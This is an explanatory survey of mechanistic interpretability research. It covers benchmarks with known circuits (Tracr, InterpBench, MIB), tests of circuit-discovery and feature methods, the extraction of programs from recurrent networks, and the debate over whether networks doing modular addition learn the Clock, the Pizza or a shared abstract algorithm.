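In the compiled network, each token's list has 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, mainly which token it is and its position. One of these is 1 if the token is x and 0 otherwise. The other two start empty and will hold is_x and frac_prevs. An MLP carries out the program's first line by writing a 1 in the is_x place wherever the token is x.

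An attention head carries out the other two lines. Its weights give every pair of positions a score, which is 100 if the program allows the first to look at the second and 0 if not:

| | Looks at 0 | Looks at 1 | Looks at 2 | Looks at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

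Attention heads turn scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. For position 2, the three allowed positions get e¹⁰⁰ each and the forbidden one gets e⁰ = 1, so the shares are almost exactly one third each, with about 10⁻⁴⁴ left for position 3. Tracr also puts a start token before the text for heads to attend to when nothing else qualifies, but its share is negligible here. Another set of weights takes is_x from each position, averages it using these shares, and writes the result into the place for frac_prevs. At position 2 this gives (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3, as the program requires.

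Tracr computes these weights in six steps. It draws a graph of the program's operations, then works out which values each variable can take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited. It then translates each operation into an attention head or an MLP and assigns these to layers so that each result is computed before another operation uses it. Finally, it gives each variable its own place in the lists and fills in the weight matrices. The example needs only one MLP and one head, but the layers must alternate between attention and MLP, starting with attention and ending with an MLP, so the network has two more layers that do nothing.

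A researcher can apply an interpretability method to such a network without using the program, then compare the resulting explanation with the program. An explanation that the head computes a maximum, or that an idle layer matters, is wrong.

### Are compiled networks too easy?

Compiled networks are easier to interpret than trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and each variable is stored separately, without superposition. A crude method that reported every part with non-zero weights would do well on compiled networks but would be useless on a trained network, where nearly all weights are non-zero.

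Lindner and colleagues accept this, and describe tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Failure to find a variable that has its own labelled place is good evidence against a method, while success shows little about harder cases. But they also point out that a method might depend on some property of trained networks that compiled ones lack, so even failure isn't conclusive.

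Compiled networks can be made harder to interpret by rotating the lists of numbers, so that each variable is spread across many entries, or by compressing the lists. Lindner and colleagues froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix to compress each list into fewer numbers. They trained it both to produce the right output and to match the original network's results after each layer. The network that counts x's still worked with 6 numbers per token instead of 14. It had dropped the entries for the letters a, b and c, which the program doesn't need, and had stored the entries for position in superposition.

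Compression worked less well for a program that sorts numbers. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs matched the original's only partly, with an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original stores a token's target position as a set of switches, one per position, with exactly one on. The compressed network appeared to store it as a single number. Training had changed how the network did the task, even though it explicitly discouraged such changes. The program no longer exactly described the network, so researchers could not use it to check a method's answer.

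### Training a network to follow a program

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers built to have both trained weights and a known program. The programs for 85 of them come from Tracr, and the last network follows a simplified version of the name-completion circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

To make such a network, Gupta and colleagues first assign each step of the program to an attention head or an MLP, leaving some heads without a role. During training, they penalise the network if its normal output is wrong. They also carry out an interchange intervention on an assigned part, make the same swap in the program, and penalise any difference between the two results. These steps come from an earlier technique called interchange intervention training. Gupta and colleagues found that it isn't enough, so they added a penalty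 for any change in the output when they swap the activations of a part without a role.

A small example shows why the extra penalty matters. Suppose the program is 3x+2, and the network adds up three units. The assigned unit holds 3x+2, and the other two hold x and −x, which cancel, so the output is right. If the base is 1 and the source is 4, overwriting the assigned unit with its source value gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the program's output for 4, so the earlier technique detects no error. But overwriting the unit that holds x gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although overwriting a unit without a role should leave the output at 5.

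Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until every swap gave the right result on a separate set of inputs. The known answer therefore includes the algorithm and which head carries out each step, but not how the head's weights do it.

Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with ordinary ones in two ways. For the program that counts x's, they measured how far the distribution of weights in one layer differed from that of a network trained normally on the same task. The difference, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.16 for their network and 6.87 for the compiled one. This is limited evidence of similarity, because shuffling all the weights of a network would destroy everything it had learned without changing their distribution. The second comparison is more informative. They ran a circuit-discovery method on networks of each type, ablated the parts it rejected,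 and recorded how accuracy changed as the method became stricter. Over five tasks, the results for their networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those for ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled ones.

### How reliable are the known circuits?

The claim that a network follows its program also needs checking. When Gupta and colleagues swapped the activations of single parts outside the circuit, the output hardly ever changed. The largest effect was in the network that counts x's, where swapping one part changed 9% of the outputs. Overwriting parts with zeros had a much larger effect in a network that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets. Half of the parts outside the circuit each changed at least about 75% of the outputs, and at least one changed them all.

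This is partly because the training penalises only parts whose contribution varies with the input. A head may add 5 to the output on every input without being penalised, because swapping one 5 for another changes nothing. Setting the head's contribution to zero removes the 5 and ruins the answer. Gupta and colleagues note that the result may mean their circuits are "not entirely true", but also that researchers widely consider zero ablation unreliable.

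Gupta and colleagues also replaced every part outside the circuit at once with its average activation, and only two of the 16 main networks still got everything right. Constant contributions can't explain this, because averaging leaves a constant unchanged. The network that counts x's no longer gave any answer within 0.05 of the correct one, and only 84% of its answers were within 0.25, which is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. Many small shifts may have added up, or the outside parts may have been standing in for one another, like the backup units described earlier. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing so many activations at once can also put a network into a state it never normally enters. When they trained the remaining networks for the collection, they swapped random groups of outside parts together to discourage backups.

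These known circuits are still much better than the ones researchers used before, which other researchers had found by hand. Gupta and colleagues examined Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small and found that some parts outside it affect the output more than some parts inside it. The first MLP, which Wang and colleagues did not study, changes the output in 99.9% of cases. A method that included this MLP would score lower for disagreeing with the circuit found by hand, although it might well be right.

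### What circuit-discovery methods score

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on their 16 main networks. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output, replacing what each connection carries with its value from another input and deleting the connection if the output hardly changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the effects of all connections at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the activations. A variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients at several points between the two inputs, since a gradient at a single point can be misleading. The last two methods are versions of subnetwork probing, which learns a mask that switches off as many units or connections as possible while preserving the output.

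Each method ranks the connections by importance. Its score, called the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

ACDC did best overall, and plain EAP did worst. If we pick one of ACDC's 16 scores and one of EAP's at random, ACDC's is higher about 91% of the time. Against probing with unit masks, ACDC's is higher 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied largely on hand-made circuits, had found no clear difference between ACDC and probing, so testing on known circuits settled the question. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, because the difference between them was not statistically significant. But with only 16 networks, the test could easily miss a real difference.

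EAP's poor result may be partly an effect of the test. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained them until every swap came out right. Such small gradients give EAP, which relies on them, little information. This weakens their argument that a method that fails on the collection will also fail on large language models, because EAP might fail on these networks for a reason that does not apply to ordinary ones.

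The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares many methods on the same tasks in four language models. It also applies them to one small transformer, trained with InterpBench's approach to follow a known circuit. Nobody knows the language models' true circuits, so for those models *MIB* measures how well the circuit a method finds reproduces the model's preference for the correct answer. If the full model's preference is 4, the preference with everything ablated is 0, and the circuit's is 3, the circuit scores 0.75. *MIB* repeats this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and averages the scores' distances from 1, so a method whose circuits always match the model would get 0.

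The transformer with the known circuit and GPT-2 small both do the name-completion task, which makes their results easy to set side by side:

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit (1 is best) | Distance from GPT-2 small (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact effect of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, replacing with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, replacing with values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
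| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The methods rank differently in the two columns. Measuring each connection's effect exactly, rather than estimating it as EAP does, gives the best circuits for GPT-2 small but does worse than chance on the known circuit. EAP with averages is second best on the known circuit but far behind the others on GPT-2 small.

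Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the exact method failed. They ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, and it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. They also expected methods that use values from another input to do well on the language models, because the evaluation there uses the same kind of replacement. That would explain why EAP with averages looks so poor in the second column. It also means a good distance partly reflects a match between the method and the test.

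The first column's evidence is thin because it comes from a single network. The random ranking scored 0.44 rather than 0.5, which suggests differences of a few hundredths mean little. But a gap between 0.28 and 0.81 is hard to attribute to noise. At the least, a circuit that reproduces a model's outputs well may not consist of the parts of the model that produce them.

Later work has mostly tried to improve the scores in the second column. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The most successful ideas were to average the rankings of several methods and to discard connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of examples. Both improved the scores on language models. None of the new methods has a score on the known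 circuit, so we don't know whether they also find true circuits more often.

### A toy task as a control

Researchers can also use a toy task to check the method of a single study. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' circuits for copying common and rare tokens, and found no reliable sign that the models copy them in different ways. A negative result like this is informative only if the tests would have detected a real difference.

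They therefore trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. After one cue, the network must find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token after it. After the other, it must ignore the text and answer from a fixed, memorised table. In six of the trained networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules depend on different groups of parts. In these networks, the circuit-discovery procedure found a different circuit for each rule, and the circuits also did different things.

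The control uses ordinary training, so the objection to compiled networks does not apply. However, the known answer is only that two groups of parts differ, and nobody knows exactly what each group computes. The difference between looking something up in the text and recalling it from memory is also large, so a procedure that detects it might still miss a subtle difference between common and rare tokens.

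### Looking for variables and features

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter, but not what their activations represent. Mueller and colleagues test separately whether a method can find that out. For two-digit addition, the proposed algorithm has a variable for the carry, which is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If a method has found the carry in a model's activations, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score, called interchange-intervention accuracy, is the share of such replacements that produce the predicted answer.

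One of the methods they tested is the sparse autoencoder, a second network meant to undo superposition. It learns to rewrite a list of activations as a much longer list with only a few non-zero entries, in the hope that each entry stands for one feature. The fairest test would use data in which the features are known, like the five directions of the pentagon, so that researchers could count how many the autoencoder recovers. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their tests because networks that each do a single small task have too few features for this.

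Mueller and colleagues found that, on the language models, sparse autoencoder features were no better than the plain entries of the activation lists. For the carry in Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, the average accuracy across layers was 38% with a sparse autoencoder, 47% with the plain entries and 54% with distributed alignment search, the best method. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it learns directions in the activations that make the proposed algorithm's predictions come true, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without using the algorithm.

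In Gemma 2, a smaller model, all of these methods scored between 31% and 33%. We don't know how Gemma adds numbers, so the methods may have missed the carry, or there may be no carry to find. Testing them on a network trained to carry would remove this ambiguity, because a low score there could only mean that the method had failed.

### From hidden states to programs

The most ambitious methods try to recover the whole program automatically, an idea older than mechanistic interpretability. Around 1990, researchers trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a list of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In 1992, Giles and colleagues showed how to turn such a network into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. An automaton that checks whether a text contains an even number of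 1s needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Giles and colleagues divided the range of each activation into intervals, treated each combination of intervals as a state, recorded which state each symbol led to, and merged states that behaved alike.

John Kolen objected in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that the resulting machine depends on how the observer divides up the hidden states. Suppose a network has a single activation h, which it replaces with (h + x)/2 each time it reads a symbol x, either 0 or 1. If we split the range from 0 to 1 into halves, h is in the lower half after a 0 and the upper half after a 1, so we get a two-state automaton that remembers the last symbol. Quarters give four states and a memory of the last two symbols, and eighths give eight states and a memory of the last three. Nothing in the network favours one of these automata over the others.

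Liao (2024), in *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describes a more recent method, MIPS, which he developed with colleagues at MIT. It also works on recurrent networks, but it looks for divisions already present in the hidden states instead of imposing a grid. MIPS first searches for the simplest network that can do a task. It then uses the kinds of symmetry described in the previous section to put the weights into a standard form, for example by choosing new hidden-state coordinates that make most weights zero. Next, it checks whether the hidden states fall into clusters, which it can represent as bits, or onto a regular grid, which it can represent as whole numbers. If they do, it looks for exact formulas that connect the inputs, these bits or numbers, and the outputs, and writes them as a Python program.

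One of the tasks is to add two binary numbers. The hidden states of the trained network form four clusters, and MIPS represents them with two bits. One turns out to be the digit of the answer, and the other is the carry. For 3 + 1, which is 011 + 001 in binary, the network reads the digits from right to left:

| Step | Digits read | Carry from before | Digit of the answer | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
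| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 100, binary for 4. Engineers call this procedure a ripple adder and build it into computer chips. MIPS was not given the procedure in advance. The carry in the program corresponds to a visible division among the network's hidden states, so the program is better evidence about the network's algorithm than one that only gives the same answers. Kolen's objection also has less force here, because an observer has little choice about how to divide four separate clusters.

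MIPS converted 32 of 62 networks into Python. It is unclear what the 30 failures mean, because MIPS may have missed bits or whole numbers in some of these networks, while others may work with continuous quantities that have no natural division. The successes may also be easier cases than they seem, because the search for the simplest network favours networks that are easy to convert. A larger network trained on the same task might be just as accurate but have hidden states that don't form clusters.

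## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm?

The transformers that Wen and colleagues trained on bracket matching reached very different solutions. If this is typical, researchers will have to explain every network separately. The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on the same task usually learn the same algorithm, in which case an explanation of one network would cover many others. Interpretability researchers have argued about this hypothesis most in the case of modular addition.

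### A network that adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer with roughly 227,000 weights to add two numbers modulo 113. The task has 12,769 possible inputs. The network reads three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. Every number is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. Training gives each token a list of 128 numbers, called its embedding. One layer of four attention heads combines the embeddings of a and b, and an MLP with 512 ReLU units processes the result. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

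Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs, or about 3,800. After about 1,400 passes through these pairs, the network had memorised them but failed on the others. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Since the network had never trained on those pairs, it must have learned something more general than a table of answers.

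### The Clock

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because the hours start again after 12. Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network adds in a similar way, on a circle with 113 places instead of 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

Each number a becomes an angle θa = 2πka/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle. With k = 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before. The algorithm has three steps:

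1. Represent a by the point (cos θa, sin θa) on the circle, and b by (cos θb, sin θb).
2. Add the angles with the identities cos(θa+θb) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb and sin(θa+θb) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(θa+θb) cos θc + sin(θa+θb) sin θc, which equals cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a+b−c is a multiple of p, that is, when c is the right answer. Step 3 is easy for a network because cos θc and sin θc don't depend on the input, so they can be weights. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and a layer of weights can only compute weighted sums of its inputs.

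For p = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart. To add 3 and 5, the algorithm starts from the points (−0.90, 0.43) and (−0.22, −0.97). Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62 and a sine of (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78. These are the coordinates of the point at 51.4°, where the number 1 is. The scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
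| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

### Why one frequency is not enough

With seven numbers, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the next-best answer. With 113, neighbours on the circle are only 3.2° apart, so the gap shrinks to 1 − cos 3.2°, or 0.0015. A different k changes which answers come closest but not the gap, because 113 is prime and the numbers always fill the same 113 places. The network turns scores into probabilities the same way attention heads turn scores into shares. To make the right answer ten times as likely as the next-best one, it would have to multiply its scores by about 1,500. That would take large weights, which the training procedure penalises.

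Adding up several frequencies avoids this problem. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores of some answers are:

| Distance from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
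| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, but at frequency 35 it scores close to the minimum. When the scores are added across frequencies, answers that are off by 16 have the highest total of any wrong answers. The right answer's total is 2.41 higher than theirs, a gap more than 1,500 times as large as with one frequency.

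### Evidence for the Clock

Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings, which rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a sum of waves with frequencies from 1 to 56 (higher frequencies repeat the same waves). Random numbers would contain all 56 frequencies to a similar degree, but the embeddings contained only six, and the later parts of the network used only five of those.

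The activations gave more specific evidence. In the identity cos(θa+θb) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb, the two products have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. In the combination of ReLU units that the output relies on at frequency 14, the measured coefficients of these products were 44.6 and −43.6. At each of the five frequencies, the cosine and sine of θa+θb explained 93% to 98% of the variation in such combinations. For 433 of the 512 individual units, a formula with one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation.

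Finally, Nanda and colleagues removed waves from the scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network much worse, while removing any other did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the network's error by 70%, which suggests that the other waves were noise. Replacing the activations of the 433 units with the fitted formulas left the accuracy unchanged.

These tests leave little doubt that the network uses waves at these five frequencies. The evidence for the multiplication in step 2 is weaker. An attention head can multiply because both the strength of its attention and the values it copies depend on the input. But only two of the four heads did so, at frequencies 35 and 52, while the other two mainly made the embeddings larger. At the remaining three frequencies, the products had to come from the ReLU units, and Nanda and colleagues did not explain how these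 units produce them.

They also applied their tests to earlier stages of training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network's accuracy hardly changed, but removing the five frequencies damaged its answers on the training pairs more and more. The network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the Clock, while still getting the training pairs right. The sudden improvement on new pairs came afterwards, while training was removing what remained of the memorised solution.

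Four more networks with different random starting weights passed the same tests, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Changing the frequency only moves the numbers to different places on the circle, so it seems reasonable to say the networks use the same algorithm with different settings.

### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had fixed attention, in which a head always gives every token equal weight. A fixed attention layer can add the embeddings of a and b but cannot multiply them. The networks with fixed attention still learned the task perfectly, and in many of them the embeddings still formed circles.

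Half the sum of two points on a circle is their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. Its coordinates are:

- (cos θa + cos θb)/2 = cos((θa−θb)/2) × cos((θa+θb)/2)
- (sin θa + sin θb)/2 = cos((θa−θb)/2) × sin((θa+θb)/2)

The last factor in each line is a coordinate of the point on the circle at half the total angle. The shared factor moves this point towards the centre and, if negative, to the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one diameter. The diameters for different sums cut the disc into slices like a pizza, and the network has to find the pair of opposite slices that contains the midpoint.

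To get the total angle, the network must double the midpoint's angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Taking absolute values does both. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |z| = max{0, z} + max{0, −z}. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t. Subtracting the absolute value of the midpoint's second coordinate from that of its first therefore gives roughly the cosine of the total angle, and the same calculation on axes turned by 45° gives the sine. The score of an answer c is then approximately the Clock's score, cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), multiplied by |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|.

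For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.27). Subtracting the absolute values of its coordinates gives 0.29, and doing the same on the turned axes gives 0.38. The point (0.29, 0.38) is at 52.7°, close to 51.4°, the angle for the number 1. The scores are 0.48 for 1, 0.31 for 2 and 0.29 for 0, so the right answer scores highest without multiplying the inputs. Networks combine absolute values in a more complicated way, but the principle is the same.

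The extra factor makes some sums harder than others. These four pairs all add up to 1 modulo 7:

| Pair | Clock's score for 1 | Pizza's score for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

The numbers 2 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the centre, where all the slices meet. A small disturbance can push the midpoint into the wrong slice.

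Zhong and colleagues found that networks make up for this by running several Pizzas in parallel. When they removed all but one circle from the embeddings of a fixed-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and with six it was 100%. The last three circles had double the frequencies of the first three. Doubling the angles brings together numbers on opposite sides of a circle, so each of the last three circles works best for the pairs on which the circle with half its frequency fails.

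### Telling the two apart

Both algorithms give the right answer for every pair, so distinguishing them requires other measurements. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score of the right answer depends on the difference a−b. They divided the score's variation among pairs with the same difference by its variation among all pairs, and called this ratio distance irrelevance. It is near 0 if the difference largely determines the score, as in the Pizza, and near 1 if the difference hardly matters. The ratio was 0.17 in their example with fixed attention and 0.85 in their example with ordinary attention.

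Another measurement, gradient symmetricity, compares how the score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. A network that only adds the two embeddings should respond to both in the same way. The average similarity was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention. In an exact Clock, the two responses point in directions that differ by the angle θa−θb, so their similarity averages 0 over all pairs. By this measure, the network with ordinary attention is closer to the Clock than to the Pizza but is not an exact Clock.

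Removing circles was the most direct test, because the two algorithms should then fail in different ways. With only one circle left, the fixed-attention network failed for particular differences between a and b, as it should if it uses the Pizza algorithm. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza's formula explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's remaining scores, compared with 75% for the Clock's.

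A similar comparison supports the Clock in Nanda and colleagues' network, at least for the final scores. The Clock's formula explained 95% of the variation in those scores. It could have explained only about 81% if the scores had contained the Pizza's extra factor.

### Which networks learn which

Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions to find out when each algorithm appears. Networks learned the Pizza when attention was mostly fixed and the Clock when it was mostly ordinary, with a fairly sharp change between the two. Wider networks learned the Clock only with a larger share of ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width adds more to what the ReLU units can do than to what attention can do. Networks near the boundary may run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

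All of these comparisons leave out networks whose embeddings do not form clean circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers met the criterion for circles. In other networks, the embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how the networks without clean circles add, so they identified no algorithm for most of the networks they trained.

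Other researchers have found the same patterns under different conditions. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), a study of how such networks train, also reports the Pizza. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a different training method and a network whose weights also formed waves, though its units square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Squaring is another way to multiply, since (x+y)² contains the product 2xy.

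### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by Gavin McCracken and four colleagues, argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem from number theory. According to this theorem, one can add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, because 91 = 7 × 13. For 50 + 51, the remainders modulo 7 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. The remainders modulo 13 are 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10 modulo 13. The only number from 0 to 90 with remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13 is 10, so 50 + 51 equals 10 modulo 91.

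The theorem does not help with 113, because 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with approximate groups of numbers. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle, so a unit that responds to the right answer also responds to answers that are off by 8 or 16. They call such a set of neighbours an approximate coset. Neighbours differ by 42 at frequency 35, by 11 at frequency 41, by 35 at frequency 42, and by 50 at frequency 52. Each frequency therefore narrows the answer down to a different set of numbers, and only the right answer fits all of the frequencies perfectly.

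They also prove that a few frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and the right answer must beat every other by at least 0.1 × m. Four frequencies achieve this with probability at least one half when the modulus is 113, and twelve do when it is a million. The number grows with the logarithm of the modulus, as in the exact theorem. McCracken and colleagues measured this kind of growth in networks with fixed attention, ordinary attention and no attention. They also trained networks to add modulo 66, which is not prime, and all the architectures favoured frequencies that divide 66, for which the groups are exact.

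Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings are an exception, because they use every possible frequency, which would be 56 frequencies for a modulus of 113. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

A more general difficulty is that the account is very broad. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that any unit whose response forms a wave satisfies their definition of responding to an approximate coset. Once researchers know that a network's units respond in waves, calling its algorithm an approximate Chinese remainder theorem adds little about how the network combines a and b. McCracken and colleagues intend the account to be broad, since they describe an abstract template that very different circuits can carry out. They compare it to a standard method for searching a graph, which remains the same whether the program stores its data in a list or a queue.

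### Does the Clock exist?

In a follow-up by largely the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue more specifically that the Clock is possible in theory but that ordinary training does not produce it. They start from the finding that a typical unit in the first ReLU layer adds a wave in a to a wave in b, so its input to the ReLU is cos(θa+φ) + cos(θb+φ′), where the constants φ and φ′ shift the two waves.

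If φ and φ′ are equal in every unit, the whole group of units depends only on the two coordinates of the midpoint, as in the Pizza. If they are unrelated, the units keep all four coordinates of the two original points, and the possible activations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the Clock, in which the units would depend only on the sum of the angles.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured these shifts in hundreds of networks. With both fixed and ordinary attention, the two shifts were usually close to equal. They also examined a group of units with the same frequency in each of the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed Clock and the Pizza, two directions captured more than 99% of the variation in the group's activations, which formed a disc.

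Their other measurements fit this conclusion less well. They compared architectures with a statistic that is 0 when two sets of results have the same distribution. For the shifts, the statistic was 0.03 between networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention, and 0.29 between networks that add the two embeddings and networks that keep them separate. For gradient symmetricity, the corresponding figures were 0.78 and 1.35. The first is more than half the second, although they describe the two kinds of attention as close on both measures.

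A pure disc also would not explain the results of removing circles. A network that has only the midpoint on a single circle should fail when the two numbers are nearly opposite, but the network with ordinary attention did not fail. The small part of the activations that the disc leaves out may explain this. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some units in these networks that contain products of the two inputs, and they describe attention as a weak way of multiplying.

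A proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) shows that a network's final scores can reveal little about its mechanism. The proof covers a network without attention in which each unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b, with random, unrelated shifts, and then applies a ReLU. As the number of units grows, the probability that the network gives the right answer approaches 1. Averaged over the shifts, each unit contributes 0.135 × cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) to the score of c. This is the Clock's formula, without the Pizza's extra factor, even though no part of the network multiplies a quantity from a by a quantity from b.

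Researchers have not settled on the newer account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, still describes the algorithm in these networks as based on trigonometric identities.

### Same at one level, different at another

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. Every network here computes the same input-output function, and nearly every explanation involves waves at a few frequencies, so the universality hypothesis looks right at this level of description. But the Clock and the Pizza follow different steps. The Clock multiplies to get a point on the circle, while the Pizza adds to get a point inside it and takes absolute values. In terms of Marr's three levels, McCracken and colleagues see the similarity at a level above the steps, and Zhong and colleagues see the difference in the steps themselves.

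Which description is more useful depends on what someone wants to predict. The approximate Chinese remainder account predicts how many frequencies a network will need for a new modulus, and for this it makes no difference whether the network multiplies. It does not predict which sums will fail if someone removes all but one circle. For that we need to know how the network combines a and b. (Researchers have had a similar dispute about networks that learn to combine permutations.)

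However, the disagreement is partly factual. Whether the first layer of a network with ordinary attention depends on the sum of the angles or on the midpoint is a question about its activations. Measurements so far suggest that it depends mostly on the midpoint, and that the remainder may matter more than its size implies.

### Agreement in training, disagreement on new inputs

The 12,769 pairs are the only possible inputs in modular addition, so two networks that get them all right always give the same outputs. Most tasks allow inputs that training never covers. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak showed in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) that networks can agree throughout training and then differ on such inputs.

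Turner and colleagues' simplest network has two units and four weights. Its state starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) after 10 units of time. They trained 10,000 of these networks from random starting weights and found qualitatively different solutions. Some networks reach the target and stay near it, some circle through it repeatedly, and others pass through it and fade to zero. The task specifies only where the state should be at time 10, so it does not favour any of these solutions.

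They then trained 400 larger recurrent networks, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network receives two pulses and has to produce a third after a delay equal to the interval between them, which was 20 to 50 steps in training. One network begins a countdown at the first pulse, and the second pulse moves the countdown back to an earlier point. This works for all the training intervals, but if the second pulse comes much later, the countdown finishes first and the network responds too early. Another network repeats the same cycle of states while it waits for the second pulse, so it has no countdown that could run out.

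Turner and colleagues drew a simplified graph of each network's states and the moves between them. The 400 networks for each task produced only a few different graphs, which is encouraging for interpretability because a researcher would have to explain a handful of algorithms rather than 400. But which graphs appear depends on the architecture. For the interval task, the most common graph among networks built from gated recurrent units, a more elaborate design, did not appear in any of the 400 standard networks.

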